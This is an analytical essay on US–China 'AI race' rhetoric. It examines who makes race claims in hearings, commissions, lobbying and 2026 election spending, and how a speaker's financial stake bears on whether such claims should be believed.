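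A body's mandate is a kind of interest, because a security commission that found no threat would have little to recommend. Such a commission is also where one would expect people to report real threats, and the counts cannot show which of these explains its warnings. Some of the counts are also high because Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells searched government websites for texts that discussed AI together with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so "security" was bound to rank high. Their study is good evidence of which public bodies speak for the nation and which scientists speak for humanity, but it had no separate group for companies, so it provides little evidence of what business wants.

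### Who spoke at the Senate's AI hearings

Business was well represented at the six hearings on "Oversight of AI" that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) classified the 21 witnesses by affiliation and grouped passages from 15 hours of recordings into themes.

Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and puts industry's share at ten of sixteen. The paper's own list has 21 names, which divide as follows:

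| Witnesses | Number |
|---|---|
| People then working at technology companies | 8 |
| Researchers whom Leach also links to the industry | 3 |
| Former AI company insiders | 2 |
| Other academics | 4 |
| News and broadcasting executives | 3 |
| State election official | 1 |

Eight of 21 is 38 percent. The share reaches 62 percent, close to Leach's ten of sixteen, only if it includes everyone with a past or partial connection to the industry. That would group Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI companies, with Sam Altman of OpenAI. "Overwhelmingly" is too strong. It is easier to establish that nobody on the list came from a trade union or a consumer group, although senators discussed jobs and fraud.

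Leach found three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators repeated. Two of them were that AI would bring enormous benefits, such as curing cancer, and that nobody could stop it. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip designer Nvidia, said the AI genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. The idea that nobody can stop AI, like the claim that China will build it anyway, makes rushing look less dangerous.

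Leach calls the remaining idea AI nationalism, the belief that American companies are building technology that carries the country's values. Rijul Gupta, who ran the company DeepMedia, contrasted China's state-led approach to regulation with Europe's rights-based approach and America's market-led one, and warned senators against copying China's rules. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI, not the technology itself. Senator Chris Coons worried that China's government was making AI reinforce Communist Party values, and wanted AI that would strengthen open markets and democracy. In Leach's reading, such statements together make strict rules look un-American.

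Gupta's testimony does connect patriotism with light rules, but the link is weaker elsewhere. Coons's concern could just as well support a law requiring AI systems to respect democratic values. Leach quotes Altman asking Congress to spare small companies, but Altman also told the same hearing that a new federal agency should license the most powerful models. Leach gives representative examples but no counts, so readers can't tell how often witnesses made the connection.

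Dally's testimony contains the clearest sign of a particular interest. He asked senators to balance national security against "preserving the U.S. lead", although in most race claims the lead is what makes the country secure. Treating the two as competing goals makes sense for a company whose chip sales the government restricts on security grounds.

### The "AI cold war" and who counts as American

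*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, traces the phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 article in Wired. He and Heeks searched two academic databases for the phrase and reviewed the 62 relevant publications that had appeared by 2024. They also reviewed policy documents from government agencies, congressional commissions and think tanks, which they picked by hand because there were too many to search systematically.

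Scholars who accept the phrase "AI race" argue that AI has both civilian and military uses, that software is harder to contain than missiles, and that both countries' armed forces are investing heavily. Critics answer that China's strength is exaggerated, that talk of a race serves American technology companies and defense contractors, and that it makes cooperation harder. They say much of this talk in the United States comes from companies seeking lighter rules and public money, while in China it comes from the state, which uses it to mobilize the rest of society.

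The evidence about motive is thin. Bryson and Malikova (2021), cited by He and Heeks, only ask whether some of the claims could "be intended to disrupt new regulation". Others infer the speakers' motives from how the speakers benefit. Many use the same example, the 2021 final report of the commission that Eric Schmidt chaired, so the 62 publications provide far fewer than 62 independent pieces of evidence. He and Heeks also report that some critics think the speakers sincerely believe what they say.

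One critique of AI race rhetoric concerns who counts as "we". McInerney (2024) argues that arms-race rhetoric revives older Western fears of Asia, including the hostility toward Japan in the 1980s. McInerney tracked American coverage in 2022 and 2023 through daily news alerts for eight search phrases and examined the articles' assumptions. In July 2023, for example, an Air Force general suggested that American military AI would be more ethical than its rivals' because the United States is a "Judeo-Christian society". Another commentator traced China's advantage in data to Confucius. Both treated a contest between governments as one between peoples, although millions of Americans have family ties to the people on the other side.

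This has harmed some of those Americans. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. Journalists who examined the cases found that 88 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. He and Heeks report that the campaign left Chinese American scientists fearful and that some considered leaving the country, which would have deprived the United States of some of the talent that people who talk of winning the race say it needs.

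McInerney did not count how often such language appeared. Nearly all the alerts were for stories about China and the United States, so the sample can't show whether American reporters write differently about French or Israeli AI. The China Initiative also began before most of this coverage and responded to some real theft. The examples still show that speakers sometimes exclude some of the country's citizens from the "we" in claims about the race.

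### Chinese strategists on the American lead

Chinese writers also make claims about an AI race, and these usually concern the United States. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study from Lancaster University, covers all 140 articles from 1988 to 2022 in China's largest academic database whose titles contain the words for both "intelligent" and "military". The articles total more than 800,000 characters, and the study combines reading each one with counting words by software.

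Ninety of the articles, or 64 percent, mention the United States, and they refer to it more often than to all other countries combined. Interest was slight until 2015. It grew after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy, a plan to keep its military lead through new technology, and after AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat one of the world's best players in 2016. The White House published two reports on AI later that year, and China's national plan, which some analysts think closely resembles them, followed in July 2017.

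These articles make arguments familiar from Washington. Hu Xiaofeng, of the Chinese military's National Defence University, wrote in 2016 that China could make up for late mechanization by buying equipment, but that an army that missed the shift to AI "may never catch up". Alexandr Wang made the same point in his letter to Trump, warning of "staying behind". Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that a backward country falls under others' control and that China urgently needed to develop military AI. The company makes military electronics, so Wang Li and Alexandr Wang had much the same stake in what they advised.

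Li Hao and Du Yanbo disagreed, warning in 2022 that hasty adoption of AI could bring the army "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". The study found few others like them. It found that most authors admired American AI and wrote about narrowing the gap with the United States, not overtaking it. That should reassure Americans only a little, since people who think they are behind usually talk about catching up first.

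Most of the writers were officers, defense engineers and academics at military institutions, who tend to favor spending on military AI. They published openly and did not state the military's official position. The collection ends in 2022, so the spread of ChatGPT could have influenced only the last few articles.

Chinese state media sound different when they address foreigners. In September 2026, Liang Xiao (2026) wrote in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, for English-language readers of the official weekly Beijing Review, that the question was whether the powers could compete without "domination or permanent confrontation". The same month, experts quoted by the Chinese newspaper Global Times said that Americans who wanted to slow AI down and Americans who didn't were both trying to contain China. The Russian state outlet Sputnik repeated this in English in *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed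 to Contain China* (2026). These experts treated all Americans as one actor with one purpose, just as Americans who make claims about the race treat all Chinese. Anyone who believes these experts has no reason to consider an American offer to slow down.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

American companies often justify their speed by saying that China is trying to reach AGI first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China is not. They wrote that most of the influential policy advisers in Beijing doubted that AGI was near, that China's leaders had not made it a national target, and that nobody had seen signs of a state AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In their view, the race to AGI was between American companies, which used China to argue against regulation. *The three main doctrines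 on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that calls the US-China race for global dominance largely a fiction, since a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win.

Official Chinese plans mostly support Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke. The AI+ Initiative, which the State Council set out in August 2025, aims to get AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Its 90 percent target for 2030 is for the use of smart devices and AI agents, though VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, sums it up as AI in 90 percent of the economy. The government could meet the target with models well short of AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan, and gives computing power its own chapter.

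In April 2026 Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. Chan (2026) described other races to make models cheaper to run, spread them widely and put AI into robots and vehicles. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this focus partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to constraints on the industry. Those constraints could disappear, and Chinese developers might pursue AGI much harder if they had enough chips. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

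Chinese companies do talk about AGI, and Chan names DeepSeek and Alibaba as examples. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The post also reports that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, a very plain idea. To the blogger, Chinese developers now seem to take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

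Comparing the Chinese government with American companies exaggerates the difference between the two countries, because companies are the ones trying to build AGI in the United States too. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke noted that the Trump administration seemed skeptical of the idea. Neither country was in a race if that requires a national AGI project, but both are in one if company ambitions are enough, with the Chinese companies having less money and fewer chips.

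China's military and chip programs also fit the word "race" better than its AGI policy does. The armed forces have long wanted AI for defense and attack. Chan testified that the latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American-led export controls, especially in semiconductors. Few American documents about AI call as plainly for the exceptional measures that securitization theory describes. Chan compares the chip program to the Manhattan Project and says American restrictions in Trump's first term and under Biden made it urgent.

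In mid-November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that AI might undergo an "intelligence explosion", develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called it the strongest language on such risks in so authoritative a publication. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. But some Americans argue against slowing down on the grounds that Chinese officials ignore the danger, and the article makes that harder to claim.

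Ó hÉigeartaigh works on AI risk, and he and Loke want the United States and China to cooperate, which is easier to defend if China isn't racing. Advocates of speed can reasonably reply that a company a few months behind could overtake a leader that stops, whether or not its government has a target. But the Chinese plans support Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke against the more alarming claim that the United States must hurry because a rival state is racing to build AGI.

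### Who gains from race talk in China and Europe

Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that the central government describes AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about technological backwardness make the message persuasive. The government gains effort from people it can't supervise closely, and local officials and companies that respond can hope for money and approval.

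Chinese chipmakers have gained most visibly. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023. By 2025 domestic chips had 41 percent, and Huawei made about half of those. Huawei also coordinates much of the national effort to produce chips and the machines that make them, and the makers of those machines receive state support. Chinese AI developers have to work with domestic chips that are slower than Nvidia's, so a policy of self-sufficiency puts them at a disadvantage while benefiting Huawei. American chip designers and model developers disagree about export controls for similar reasons.

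Security agencies gain authority from talk of an AI race. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that AI could serve "cognitive warfare against China" and threaten its political and ideological security. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, found that ChatGPT's success had alarmed Beijing both as a sign that China was losing ground and as a danger to the regime's control of ideas. The government responded by regulating generative AI, which produces text and images. In Washington, by contrast, people usually cite the race to argue against regulation.

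Singer and Sheehan (2025) add in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese policy since 2017 has moved back and forth between control and growth, depending on how leaders judge the country's technology and economy. Companies that want looser rules may therefore have some reason to remind officials how far behind China is. Much of the burden of control falls on ordinary users, who get models that avoid sensitive political subjects. Researchers bear some too. According to a Reuters report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, China has told leading figures in its AI industry to avoid travel to the United States. The push for adoption could also eliminate jobs in China, where VandeHei puts youth unemployment at 19 percent.

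European leaders more often claim to be falling behind both the United States and China. Their remedy is usually "sovereignty", meaning AI that does not depend on foreign suppliers. He and Heeks cite research that finds "a global AI race logic" in European Union policy. The claim of falling behind can justify public money for European models and data centers, which would mostly help European developers. It can also justify looser rules, which would help every company that sells AI in Europe, and the largest of those are American. When parts of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, came into doubt in 2025, observers pointed to Brussels' new emphasis on innovation, complaints from European firms, and pressure from Washington and American technology companies. Europe's fear of falling behind could therefore benefit some of the companies it says it must catch up with. Whether Europe is behind also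 depends on the measure. By one count of company patents in 2020, the EU was level with China, though its AI industry does not match the leading American one. In South Korea, the president's chief adviser on AI promotes a national language model, and other companies complain that the project favors domestic giants, one of which used to employ him.

### Why texts don't reveal motives

In all these studies, researchers could establish who spoke, what the speaker asked for and which group the speaker claimed to represent, but not why the speaker said it. An executive who sincerely fears China and one who only wants a tax break could give a Senate committee the same testimony that America must win, and researchers would classify both statements the same way.

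Coding also can't measure persuasion. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a close comparison of two essays on AGI, examines how the essays work as rhetoric but makes no claims about whether readers accepted or resisted them. Leach comes closer to measuring persuasion, because the recordings include senators repeating the witnesses' ideas. But Booker may have known the genie metaphor long before Dally used it, and senators often invite witnesses who already agree with them.

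Comparing what one speaker says to different audiences can reveal more. Chinese strategists wrote in Chinese that their army must catch up, while state media told foreigners that the race was a bad metaphor, but this contrast reveals little because the statements came from different authors with different jobs, years apart. Private records, like the admiral's letter about German dreadnoughts in 1909, are better still. Few such records about AI are public yet, except through lawsuits or leaks. For now, the best available check is to compare a speaker's words with their sales, investments and requests to government.

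## Who makes race claims in Washington and what they gain

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, tracks race claims by American speakers from 2017, when China published its national AI plan, into Donald Trump's second term. It finds that most of the claims supported measures that would profit the people making them. Liu's companion article in Transformer, an AI policy publication that Hashim edits, draws on newspaper advertisements, company submissions, congressional hearings and campaign donations.

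Liu describes three phases of race claims. In the first, technology companies cited China to fend off regulation, and defense contractors cited it to sell AI to the Pentagon. Under Biden, officials who thought AGI might come soon used the race to justify keeping advanced chips from China. Under Trump, it became a reason for lighter rules at home and for selling American technology as widely as possible. The policy reversed even though the rival was the same, so accepting that there is a race does little to determine what a government will do.

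The article relies on selected cases. To show that companies talk about China because they profit from it, researchers would also have to look at people who make race claims with nothing to sell, and at companies that could have used the argument and didn't. Liu grants that some advocates are true believers. Rendall and colleagues likewise think that some promoters believe what they say and that others may be inflating the threat, but they cite the same study, so their agreement adds little evidence.

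### Chinese competitors as an argument against regulation

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the Senate because the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. He called Chinese internet companies "a real strategic and competitive threat". He agreed that sensitive features such as face recognition should require special consent, but said American companies would fall behind if they weren't free to innovate in those areas. Two years earlier, while courting the Chinese government, he had publicized a jog through Tiananmen Square.

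A news photographer took a picture of Zuckerberg's notes for the hearing. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group that wants tighter control of large technology companies, they included the answer "break up strengthens Chinese companies" in case a senator asked about splitting up Facebook. Facebook had therefore prepared its point about China as a reply to a specific threat to the company. Zuckerberg may still have believed it, since people also prepare honest answers to awkward questions.

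It is hard to establish what Facebook gained. Congress did not split it up and passed no general privacy law, but most bills fail, and the privacy bills also ran into a dispute over whether a federal law should override stricter state ones. The Federal Trade Commission still fined the company $5 billion in 2019 and sued the next year to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, a case the company won at trial in 2025. Facebook shut down its face recognition system in 2021, after agreeing to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit by Illinois users.

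Other companies and their lobbyists took up the argument as Congress considered antitrust bills. Sheryl Sandberg, then Zuckerberg's deputy, said in 2019 that Chinese technology companies would not be broken up. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that four of the bills endangered national security. Twelve former senior defense officials followed with a letter making much the same argument. Politico then found that all twelve had ties to organizations that large technology companies funded or had links with.

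Sandberg was wrong that Chinese companies would escape scrutiny. Beijing soon took tougher antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent, though some analysts cited by AI Now think it mainly wanted to bring private companies back under state control. The US Chamber of Commerce argued in 2022 that a federal privacy law could hold back American companies in a race with China, but China already had its own data protection law. That law does little to restrain the Chinese state, but it does restrict companies, the competitors the Chamber had in mind.

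People who accept the race can also reach the opposite conclusion about antitrust. Biden's 2021 order on competition called for answering foreign monopolies with more competition at home. Whether competition or size makes a country's industry stronger is an open question, and AI offers evidence for both. OpenAI was a small company when it overtook Google using Google's own invention, which supports the case for competition, but the cost of training the best models since then has favored large companies.

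### The commission and the Pentagon's suppliers

Liu writes that the National Security Commission on AI was packed with industry insiders. Congressional leaders and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose its 15 members. The chairman, Eric Schmidt, still owned shares in Google's parent company. Four others worked for companies that sold cloud computing: Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz was a senior scientist at Microsoft, and Andrew Moore led AI at Google's cloud business. The rest came mostly from universities, research institutes and government.

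In its 2021 report the commission asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and closer ties with its commercial suppliers. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which had employees on the commission.

It is unproven that companies won the Pentagon's cloud contract because their people sat on the commission, though the overlap looks damning. The Pentagon had been trying to buy a shared cloud since before the commission existed, and these were the obvious American bidders. The same companies would probably have won even if every commissioner had been a professor. The stronger objection is that people with a direct stake were advising Congress on how much the government should buy from companies like theirs. Congress presumably wanted members who knew the technology, and many of those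 people worked for the companies selling it.

Congress had created the commission as a temporary body to study AI, and it closed on October 1, 2021. That month Schmidt and the commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a permanent, privately funded group that advocates the same stated goals. Schmidt was also investing in AI while he chaired the commission. Anthropic named him among the investors in the $124 million funding round it announced in May 2021.

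Palantir and Scale AI had more immediate business with the armed forces. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments, said that either "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". Alexandr Wang of Scale told a House subcommittee on the armed forces that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Liu sets these statements beside the companies' contracts, worth up to $10 billion for Palantir and $249 million for Scale.

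The dates weaken the connection. Scale got its agreement in early 2022, before Wang gave that testimony in July 2023, so the testimony can't have produced it, though it may have helped with later contracts. Palantir's $10 billion is the ceiling on a ten-year agreement that the Army signed in 2025 to replace 75 existing contracts, and the Army can spend much less. Palantir had also been selling software to the military for well over a decade, so Karp was defending an established business. The contracts could equally have led to the claims, because people who work with the Pentagon every day hear a great deal about China.

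### OpenAI's pitches

Race claims at OpenAI go back almost to its founding. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Liu cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public funding to help OpenAI keep up. One official later concluded that the warning was only a sales pitch, and no good evidence of such a project has become public since. The government did not provide the money, and OpenAI raised its first billion from Microsoft in 2019. In securitization theory, Altman's warning was a securitizing move that its audience rejected.

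In March 2025, OpenAI sent its recommendations for the AI Action Plan to a more receptive White House. Liu counted more than 30 mentions of China in them, at least one for every proposal. OpenAI wanted faster construction of data centers, more use of AI by government agencies, relief from state laws, and the ability to keep training its models on copyrighted works. The Wire China quoted the company's warning that if American developers lost access to such works while Chinese developers kept it, "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI".

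The race only partly supports OpenAI's copyright request. OpenAI had a point, since Chinese developers can train on American books whatever an American court decides, and a ban would therefore hurt only companies that obey it. But the usual alternative to free use is payment rather than a ban. If OpenAI paid American authors $1 billion, the country would be no poorer, because the money would move from one group of Americans to another. The race is a reason to prevent long delays and lawsuits, which Congress could do by setting a standard fee, but it is not a reason to make authors bear the burden.

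The Action Plan that July included faster permits and more government use of AI, and left copyright out. OpenAI's influence on what the plan did include is uncertain. The White House received more than 10,000 submissions, and the administration already agreed with OpenAI about construction. In January, seven weeks before OpenAI sent its submission, Trump stood beside Altman to announce Stargate, a data center venture that its backers valued at $500 billion.

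Altman's requests also changed while the rival stayed the same. In 2023 he asked senators for a licensing agency. In May 2025 he told another Senate hearing that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", as quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). By then Republicans controlled the Senate and his company was much larger. He may have changed his mind about regulation, or he may have told each committee what it wanted to hear.

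### Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund

Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing power and electricity supply so that the free world could stay ahead of China. Around the time he published it, he started an investment firm named after it, Situational Awareness LP. Transformer reports that the fund has more than $1.5 billion, invested mainly in energy, chips and data centers, the industries that would receive the money if governments and companies took his advice.

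Aschenbrenner's case fits the idea of self-interest best, and it also gives the best evidence of sincerity, because someone who thought the essay was nonsense would be unwise to bet on it. He also talked openly about the firm when the essay came out, so readers could take his stake into account. But his investments show only that he expected a boom in AI infrastructure. He could profit from that even if China never came close to overtaking the United States, so the investments are weak evidence that he believed the warning about China that makes the essay a race claim.

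### What officials and legislators gain

The armed forces gain money from race claims, though less than they or their advocates ask for. The Pentagon's budget request for AI a little more than doubled, from roughly $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024. That was far short of the commission's fivefold increase, and the 2024 figure was only about 0.2 percent of the total defense request. Authority may matter more to civilian officials. The chip restrictions of October 2022 gave the Commerce Department power over the sales of some of the world's largest companies. Wired traced the key work on the restrictions to a few people who had overlapped in a White House science office and at CSET, the Georgetown research center that studied race language in the news. One of them, Tarun Chhabra, later went to work for Anthropic, which supports strict chip controls.

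Two of the three Trump administration officials who signed the Action Plan's introduction came from the industry. Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, Wang's company, and David Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Officials can sell their shares before they make policy, so a past job or investment doesn't necessarily mean they still stand to gain, but it does affect whom they know and whose arguments sound familiar.

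Legislators of both parties make race claims. At the May 2025 hearing, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Such claims are useful to politicians partly because they are hard to oppose. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, told Liu it was an open secret in Washington that attaching the word China to anything gets it done. According to Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine that favors a less military foreign policy, Marc Andreessen said that officials who wanted to regulate AI changed their minds when he brought up China.

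Both accounts come from interested observers, and neither compares the outcomes of bills that mentioned China with those of similar bills that didn't. Lobbyists might also keep repeating an argument because their clients like to hear it.

Some officials seemed to believe what they said about the race. Axios reporters, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, found that Biden's senior officials spoke in public about ethics, misinformation and job losses, but that in private "every background conversation" came back to China. If the race had been mainly a way to win public support, they would have talked about it more in public than in private. However, officials also use background briefings to influence what reporters write.

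### Election money in 2026

Company leaders who made race claims also put money into the November 2026 midterm elections, much of it through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Two totals for this money circulated that fall, and they measure different things.

| | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated super PACs and to groups that need not name their donors | Over $180 million |
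| Spending, all AI super PACs | Money the committees reported spending for or against federal candidates, as of November 6 | $72.3 million |
| Spending against strict regulation | The part from committees backed by venture capital and OpenAI's president | $27.9 million |
| Spending for regulation | The part from committees concerned with AI safety or with the industry's power | $44.4 million |

The first total comes from the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The others come from *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a Higher Ground Institute guide that relies on Transformer's tracker of federal filings. Subtracting spending from contributions would not show how much was left, because some contributions went to nonprofits that can pay for lobbying and general advertising as well as elections. The federal filings also omit state races, for which Meta set up its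 own super PACs. The spending total includes money from teachers' unions and Democratic donors that the Campaign Legal Center had no reason to count.

The main committee opposed to strict regulation is Leading the Future. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The committee wants a federal law that overrides state AI laws, and says it opposes policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority". The largest identified donor on the other side was Anthropic, also an AI company, which gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose network supports binding rules for the most advanced models. The Campaign Legal Center's total for "the AI industry" therefore includes donors who backed opposing policies.

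Donors on both sides make race claims. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. In 2024 he proposed that a group of democracies expand AI quickly while denying their rivals chips, then offer other governments a choice between sharing in the benefits and facing a stronger military alliance. The committees disagreed much more about rules for American companies than about whether America should win.

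Leading the Future lost all three competitive general election races it entered and had more than $20 million left. The safety network's Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost. All eleven targets of two committees hostile to the industry's political money were defeated. Gage warns that it is hard to tell how much the money did, because most of those targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Even a losing committee may affect policy, because legislators know it can spend against them next time. That influence would not appear in election results.

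Companies also gave money after the 2024 election, when it could no longer affect the result. Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inaugural fund, as did Altman and Karp personally. The fund raised $239 million in total. Such gifts are more plausibly meant to gain access to the winner, and companies with no stake in AI made them too.

### Critics, donors and rival companies

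People who criticize race claims also have interests, including those who first wrote about the claims. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, whose money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation also funds the center where Liu is a resident journalist. It has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI, and readers who think China is not racing are more likely to support slowing AI development.

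The same foundation funded CSET and the RAND Corporation, which Liu lists among the groups that appear to have shaped Biden's policy of denying China chips. It also funded a fellowship that placed AI staff in congressional offices and federal agencies. It gave OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, alongside Schmidt. One donor's money has supported both people who helped make policy in the name of the race and journalists who say the race is exaggerated, so funding is a poor guide to what a recipient will say. Liu disclosed the connection and criticized groups with the same funder, which counts in the article's favor.

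Other critics have narrower stakes. AI Now wants antitrust and privacy laws, and opponents have used claims about China to argue against them. The Campaign Legal Center wants to overturn the court rulings that allow unlimited election spending, so a higher figure for AI election spending helps its case. Teachers' unions helped fund one of the committees that attacked industry-backed candidates. These organizations depend on donors or members and gain influence when a technology company looks greedy, though they make no profit when people believe them.

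Rival companies have the largest financial stakes among those who favor stricter rules. Anthropic supports limits on chip sales to China, which hold back its Chinese competitors, while Nvidia opposes limits on the chips it sells. Safety rules could also help Anthropic if it already meets them and smaller companies would have to pay to catch up. Talk of danger can be good for business too, because a system that might decide the balance of power, or escape human control, sounds like a valuable product. This mattered to Anthropic in 2026, when investors were being asked to value it at close to $1 trillion. Its shares went on sale that November (Irish Times, 2026). OpenAI has the same reason to stress how powerful its models are.

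The Chinese government also has a stake in what Americans decide. OpenAI reported in 2026 that accounts linked to China had targeted the American debate about AI. The report deserves attention because OpenAI can see how people use its services and outsiders can't. But the company wants to build data centers that many Americans oppose, and it benefits if their opposition seems to come from abroad. Trevor Dawson of Vickers was in much the same position in 1909. He was right about the keel at Danzig, and his company stood to profit from the alarm.

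To show that foreign accounts changed the debate and didn't just join it, OpenAI or someone else would need to know how many Americans saw the messages and what they thought beforehand. American opposition to data centers has domestic causes, such as electricity bills and water use. In the 2026 elections, voters in ten states voted against the industry on 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and Gage says left-wing and right-wing populists are united on the issue.

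When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI, Doug Kelly accused American legislators who wanted more regulation of walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Kelly runs the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, though that doesn't make his accusation false. If Chinese officials want Americans to slow down, that is a reason to check whether China would slow down too, but it doesn't make Sanders's proposal wrong.

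### From gain to motive, and from motive to truth

In nearly all these cases the speaker stood to gain from the claim. How much that should lower a listener's confidence depends on how often people make such claims without believing them.

Suppose a race claim is equally likely to be true or false, and executives are fairly well informed, so 80 percent believe it if it is true and 20 percent believe it if it is false. Believers state it publicly 90 percent of the time. Disbelievers state it 60 percent of the time if they would profit and 10 percent if they wouldn't. A listener who hears one executive make the claim can then calculate two probabilities.

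| | Speaker would profit | Speaker would not profit |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker believes the claim | 60% | 90% |
| The claim is true | 56% | 74% |

If 100 executives would profit and half of them believe the claim, 45 believers and 30 disbelievers will state it, so 60 percent of the people making the claim are sincere, even though disbelievers often lie for money. The second row is calculated in the same way. If the claim is true, 84 percent of executives who would profit will state it, and if it is false, 66 percent will, so hearing it raises the chance that it is true from 50 to 56 percent.

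When a speaker profits from a claim, their testimony is almost worthless as evidence, but it never makes the claim less likely than it was before. A listener who thinks "he would say that" can reasonably ignore him and look elsewhere, but would be wrong to conclude that the danger is imaginary. Even if the listener knew that an executive was sincere, the claim would still be false one time in five, because sincere people are sometimes wrong.

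The 60 percent figure for disbelievers who would profit matters most, and nobody has measured it. The cases suggest three ways to narrow it down. One is to look for claims that go against the speaker's interests, as when a journalist criticizes groups that share her funder. Another is to compare public statements with private ones, such as Zuckerberg's notes or the Biden officials' conversations. A third is to ask whether the proposed policy would reduce the danger. It was doubtful that splitting up Facebook would affect China's strength, but buying more AI for the Pentagon has a fairly clear connection to it.

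People can also profit from the race because they believe in it. Those who think AI will decide the future of the world are more likely to start AI companies, and investors are more likely to fund founders who sound convinced. The companies that succeed will then have leaders who sincerely believe in the race and also profit from it. Financial interest may influence belief too, since an executive who hears good arguments on each side has little reason to look hard at the one that would cost the company sales. Outsiders cannot tell these executives apart, and many of the executives may not know which description fits them.

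A speaker's motive doesn't show whether a race claim is true. Wang told Trump in 2025 that Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones, and Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had a Manhattan Project for AGI. Each man ran a company that wanted government money. Tests of Chinese models supported Wang's claim, at least about how far the gap had narrowed, but the project Altman described has never come to light.

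## Safety rules and chip exports decided in the name of the race

Altman's 2017 warning about a Chinese AGI project cost the public nothing, because the officials who heard it gave him no money. Claims about the race affect other people when officials act on them. Between 2022 and 2026, American officials made several decisions on AI safety and chip exports while others urged them to consider competition with China. The officials' earlier promises, their written reasons, and press reports of who called whom sometimes show whether they would have made each decision the same way if nobody had mentioned the race.

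### California's safety bill and Biden's order

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which aimed to prevent AI catastrophes. According to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024), the bill would have required developers to safety-test models that cost more than $100 million to train, and a new state board would have overseen the work. Transformer reports that Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website asking Californians to lobby their representatives against the bill on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it mostly held companies to tests they had already promised to run.

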